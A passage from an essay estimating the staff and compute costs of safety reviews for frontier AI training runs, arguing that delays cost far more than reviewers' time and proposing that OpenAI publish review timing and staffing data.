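Neither Bernstein and colleagues' paper nor 卜's account of OpenAI's guidelines reports how many days a review takes. OpenAI's clearest figure for overhead is 20% extra computing, but that is for monitoring rather than review. The biomedical literature has decades of data on turnaround times, though the data are imperfect.

Rough prices suggest that delaying a frontier run is likely to cost far more than the reviewers' time. Suppose five people each spend two working weeks on the run's safety case, the dissenting report and the leaders' review. That is 400 hours, or $80,000 at $200 an hour. Using 10,000 B200 chips for 90 days would cost about $79 million at the lower of the two rental prices quoted earlier, so the staff time would cost about 0.1% as much as the computing. Five days of idle chips would cost $4.4 million, 55 times as much as the staff time. For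 a frontier run, a developer should therefore be willing to pay for more reviewers if that avoids a delay.

The computing for a five-minute run on one chip costs about 31 cents. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at the same hourly rate costs $33, more than 100 times as much, and starting the review sooner would not reduce that cost.

OpenAI could replace some of these guesses with measurements. For each frontier run, it could record when the team submitted its safety case, when the last leader approved it and when everything else was ready. This would distinguish how long the review took from how long it delayed the run. OpenAI could also publish the staff hours spent and how often the dissenting report led to a change. A developer could release averages over several runs without revealing what any run was for.
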